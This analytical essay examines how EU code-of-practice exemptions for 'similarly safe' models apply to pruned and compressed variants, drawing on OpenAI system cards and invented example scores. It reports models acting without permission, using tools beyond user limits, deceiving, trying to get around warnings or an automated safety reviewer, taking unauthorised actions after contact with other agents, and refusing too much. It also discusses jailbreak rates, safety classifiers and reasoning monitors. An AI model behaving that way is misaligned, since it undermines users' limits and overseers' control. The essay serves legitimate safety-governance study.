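A company can skip some duties if it shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The code lists four risks that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

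A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or the company has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models, and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
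- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets an older model serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it fully. None of the conditions requires the variant to be derived from the reference, so the reference could be the variant's parent, an earlier product or even a competitor's model. An outsider who prunes a downloaded model has the parent's weights but may lack other information needed for a full assessment, such as details of the training data, and so might be unable to use the parent as a reference.

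The other model also has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- On all relevant lightweight benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

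If information is missing or the measurements are uncertain, the company has to leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

| Duty | For a similarly safe model |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Six-monthly update of the Model Report | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
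| Published summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all the company's models qualify |
| Model Report to the AI Office, monitoring and incident reports | Still required |

The company has to justify the exemption in its Model Report, condition by condition. The AI Office sees this justification, but the public may see nothing, because the exemption also removes the duty to publish a summary. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

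Under a separate exemption, a company doesn't have to secure a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A much weaker variant of a closed model could qualify even if its parent doesn't. The comparison ignores safeguards, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing a model less capable than one they could download.

### A pruned child with one higher score

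Suppose a company prunes a model with systemic risk, repairs it by distillation, and tests both models. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Risk | Parent | Pruned child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Cyberattacks | 62% | 48% |
| Writing exploits | Cyberattacks | 40% | 31% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Biological weapons | 51% | 44% |
| Planning laboratory work | Biological weapons | 38% | 45% |
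| Changing people's opinions | Manipulation | 57% | 52% |
| Long unsupervised tasks | Loss of control | 33% | 24% |

The child meets the benchmark condition for three of the four risks. For biological weapons, the company has to deal with the 7-point gain in planning laboratory work. If each model answered 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049

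The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −3 to +17 points. The code requires the difference to be negligible, and the company can't show that by arguing that the gain isn't statistically significant, because the test doesn't rule out a 17-point gain. With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the interval would be about +4 to +10 points, so the gain would clearly be real. The company would then have to show that the gain doesn't materially increase the risk, perhaps because an attacker would also need the troubleshooting skill that the child has partly lost.

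Only relevant benchmarks count, and the company initially decides which ones are relevant. For example, Ministral 3 14B's large gain in competition mathematics might matter little for an assessment of manipulation.

The child could fail the condition about new ways of causing harm even if it scored lower than the parent on every test. If the parent is available only through an API but the company releases the child as a download, attackers could run the child where nobody monitors their requests. Samwald and colleagues list release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the possible sources of systemic risk, so the company would have to consider this difference for all four risks.

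The third condition is weak because it refers to known differences, and a company that has never tested the child's refusals doesn't know of any. However, pruning greatly reduced refusals in the experiments on small chat models, which gives reasonable grounds to suspect a problem, and the company also has to allow for missing information. It should therefore test refusals before claiming the exemption.

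If the child stays behind the API and its safeguards hold up, the company can skip outside evaluation for three risks but still needs it for biological weapons. If the child is among its most capable models, the company must also continue the six-monthly updates, because the exemption from them requires the child to qualify for every risk. The code doesn't specify whether qualifying for three of the four risks exempts the company from publishing a summary.

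Small gains could also accumulate if the company prunes the child again and uses it as the next reference. The code doesn't clearly prevent this, but comparing every variant with the fully assessed parent would.

### How OpenAI reports on its smaller models

Developers often publish a safety report, called a system card, with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first covered the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later added an appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

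OpenAI repeated most of its tests on Sol and Luna, including those for refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors, deception and hacking. It left Luna out of several others, including a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI and tests of how well a model can control its written reasoning, which matters because OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI also gave Luna no biology tests for the highest risk level, which it considered unnecessary because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the biology tests for the level below.

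Several outside organisations tested Astra, including four private companies that tried to jailbreak it. The appendix describes only OpenAI's own tests of Sol and Luna.

OpenAI mostly compared Sol and Luna with their GPT-5.6 predecessors. This helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how the smaller models differ from Astra. The alignment tests are an exception. OpenAI had revised five of them since Astra's launch, so it tested Astra again and reported results for all three models on the same versions of the tests.

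OpenAI gave Sol and Luna the same set of safeguards as their predecessors, but some safeguards must be prepared separately for each model. For example, OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which check a model's intermediate values for patterns that may indicate harmful output. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains a classifier for each one. A developer that prunes a model would face the same problem. A classifier built for Ministral 3 14B would not fit the 8B model, because their hidden dimensions differ. It would fit a 4-bit copy with the same dimensions, but the developer would still need to check that it works.

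OpenAI describes how it made Sol and Luna in one sentence, which says that they use "the same types of data and training" as Astra. It doesn't disclose whether their weights came from Astra, whether Astra was their teacher, or at what precision it serves them. They could be variants of Astra or separate models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls three earlier models a "family", but the word there describes a product range and doesn't establish that the models share a parent.

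The results for one product can be spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updated versions of the smaller GPT-6 models. OpenAI then returned to reporting on a large and a smaller model together in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The same name can also refer to more than one version of a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers received a new GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, the company's coding tool, kept the July version. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month, so anyone citing a test result for GPT-5.6 Sol needs to include the month.

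A full report on every variant would also be tedious to read. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on those models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks as one would expect, and that he tried to skip those parts. For a compressed variant, a short list of differences from the parent would be more useful than another complete card.

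### Descent and precision at other developers

Mistral and NVIDIA disclose much more than OpenAI about how they made their smaller models.

| | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Mistral's Ministral 3 | NVIDIA's *Star Elastic* models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from a larger model | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Precision | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Capability tests | Repeated for both models | Repeated for each size | Repeated for each size, with further results for rounded copies |

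Part of the difference comes from how the companies release their models. Anyone who downloads Ministral 3 can see its precision and dimensions, so Mistral would gain little by hiding them. An API provider can keep this information secret, and may have commercial reasons to do so.

OpenAI reports much more about safety than Mistral does, including refusals, which Mistral's published benchmarks don't cover. A customer choosing a variant needs both this safety information and Mistral's account of the variant's descent. The account helps identify which earlier results might apply to the variant, but only tests like OpenAI's can show whether the variant's safeguards still work.

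### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Samwald and colleagues require every signatory to have a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets levels of dangerous capability and describes the safeguards each level requires. For the four named risks, the levels must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

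OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and the two smaller models, Sol and Luna, at High. On a test of writing exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol 5.5% and Luna never.

A developer that followed this practice would classify a pruned model by its own results rather than its parent's. Pruning could then lower a model's classification from Critical to High and remove the need for the strictest safeguards. That makes sense if the dangerous ability is gone, but retraining may restore it. Brief retraining of small pruned chat models recovered most of their lost skill at function calling. The EU code requires evaluators to be at least as good as likely attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. If attackers could download the pruned model and retrain it, its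 developer should retrain it too before concluding that it is harmless.

The level doesn't follow automatically from the scores. OpenAI uses four biology tests to assess whether a model has reached High:

| Biology test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
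| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Each model passed two thresholds and missed two, and OpenAI treated both models as High. Another company might assign a lower level based on the same scores, so a variant's level is informative only alongside the results and the reasoning behind it.

A framework also has to specify when the company will test a model again. Under the EU code, the company chooses trigger points for lighter evaluations. It can base these on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. If the results cause concern, it does a fuller assessment. A trigger based only on training compute would miss most compressed variants. To cover every variant, a company could instead run the lighter evaluations before any new set of weights enters service.

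### GPT-6.1 Sol and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of its new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It released the mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks than before but worse at staying within limits users set. It could continue a task or use outside tools without permission, and OpenAI also found problems with deception.

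OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the new model "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol" and says it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. Both comparisons are with models OpenAI had already released, not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither establishes which model GPT-6.1 Sol was derived from, if any. An upgrade could be a further-trained version of the old weights or a new model sold under the same name. A shared version number doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra have weights in common, and a low price isn't evidence of compression.

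Digital Trends gives failure rates for three of the models in two safety tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stress test for computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is much better than its predecessor on both tests but slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Sol never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer in a third test.

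Under the EU code, GPT-6.1 Astra would be a poor reference for GPT-6.1 Sol because OpenAI had shelved Astra over its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra would be more plausible. GPT-6.1 Sol came within 2.1 points of GPT-6 Astra on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and matched it on the coding test DeepSWE. However, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around warnings more often, which is a difference in tendencies. OpenAI would have to explain why this difference doesn't materially increase a systemic risk. It might point out that the test for this behaviour mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out many of the controls that would stop such attempts in practice.

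OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was consistent only if it judged each model by its own behaviour. If the results for Astra, the largest model, had applied to the whole product range, its failures would have blocked Sol's release too.

### Does testing the strongest member cover the family?

Testing every variant in full would be expensive, and there is a good argument for testing mainly the strongest. A model can help with an attack only if it has the necessary ability. If the strongest member of a family can't provide dangerous help even with its safeguards removed, a weaker member can't either, even if compression has damaged its refusals. Samwald and colleagues apply similar reasoning. They require that outside evaluators get access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, but not necessarily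 to the compressed copy that most customers use.

The argument assumes that one member is the strongest at everything that matters. OpenAI's biology tests for the Critical level show how this can fail:

| Test | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral shells | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
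| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of phages and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

GPT-6 Astra is the flagship, but it came first on only one of the four tests. GPT-6 Sol narrowly beat it on two, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the fourth. Some of the differences are tiny, and no model reached a threshold, so OpenAI would probably have drawn the same conclusion whichever model it had tested. The choice could have mattered if the scores had been close to a threshold.

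A cheaper model can also make up for weakness with more attempts. Suppose a parent solves a hacking problem 30% of the time and its variant 10%, but the variant costs a fifth as much. For the price of one attempt by the parent, an attacker can make five with the variant. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41

An attacker who can tell which attempt worked would then do better with the cheaper model. Evaluators can account for this by giving the parent more attempts too. With five attempts, the parent would succeed 83% of the time, again more often than the variant.

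A more serious difficulty arises when the strongest member does have dangerous abilities and the company relies on safeguards to make it acceptable. The parent's results then cover a variant only if the variant's safeguards work as well. OpenAI's tests show that safeguards can be weaker in a smaller model:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biology requests | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
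| Resistance to severe biology jailbreaks | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Resistance to cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Unauthorised actions after finding a message board used by apparent fellow agents | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Astra and Sol responded equally safely to severe biology requests in the ordinary refusal test, but jailbreaks worked about ten times as often on Sol (18.7% against 1.8%). A developer that tested only ordinary requests would have missed this difference. Size doesn't reliably predict jailbreak resistance either, since Luna resisted cyber jailbreaks better than Sol did. OpenAI suggests that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much.

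A crude estimate shows when weaker safeguards matter more than lower ability:

relative risk = (variant's ability / parent's ability) × (variant's jailbreak rate / parent's jailbreak rate)

For cyberattacks, Sol's success rate on the exploit test was about 0.17 times Astra's, and its jailbreak rate was 2.4 times as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.4, so Sol looks less risky even though it is easier to jailbreak. In biology, Sol's jailbreak rate was about ten times Astra's, so it would have to be less than a tenth as useful to an attacker to be safer. Its scores on the Critical tests don't suggest a gap nearly that large, though those tests measure scientific prediction rather than help with weapons.

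The estimate excludes the classifiers and monitors that OpenAI adds in its products, which could remove much of the difference. These safeguards would not protect a downloadable model, because users can run it without them. The figures show that a large model's jailbreak results can be a poor guide to a smaller one's, but they don't measure the effect of compression, because OpenAI doesn't claim that Sol descends from Astra.

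A company can therefore reuse some capability results from a parent tested without safeguards, as long as a quick check finds no dangerous ability at which the variant outperforms the parent. It should test the safeguards again on each variant. This is consistent with Samwald and colleagues, who require more thorough safeguard tests when the case for acceptable risk depends more heavily on safeguards.

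A developer can retest a variant's safeguards without repeating all the work done on the parent. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and few companies could repeat that for every 4-bit copy. The fixed jailbreak test is far smaller, with about 400 prompts in each category, judging by the width of its confidence intervals. A developer could use little compute to run the attacks that succeeded on the parent against each variant, and save the automated search for variants that do worse or that it plans to release for download.
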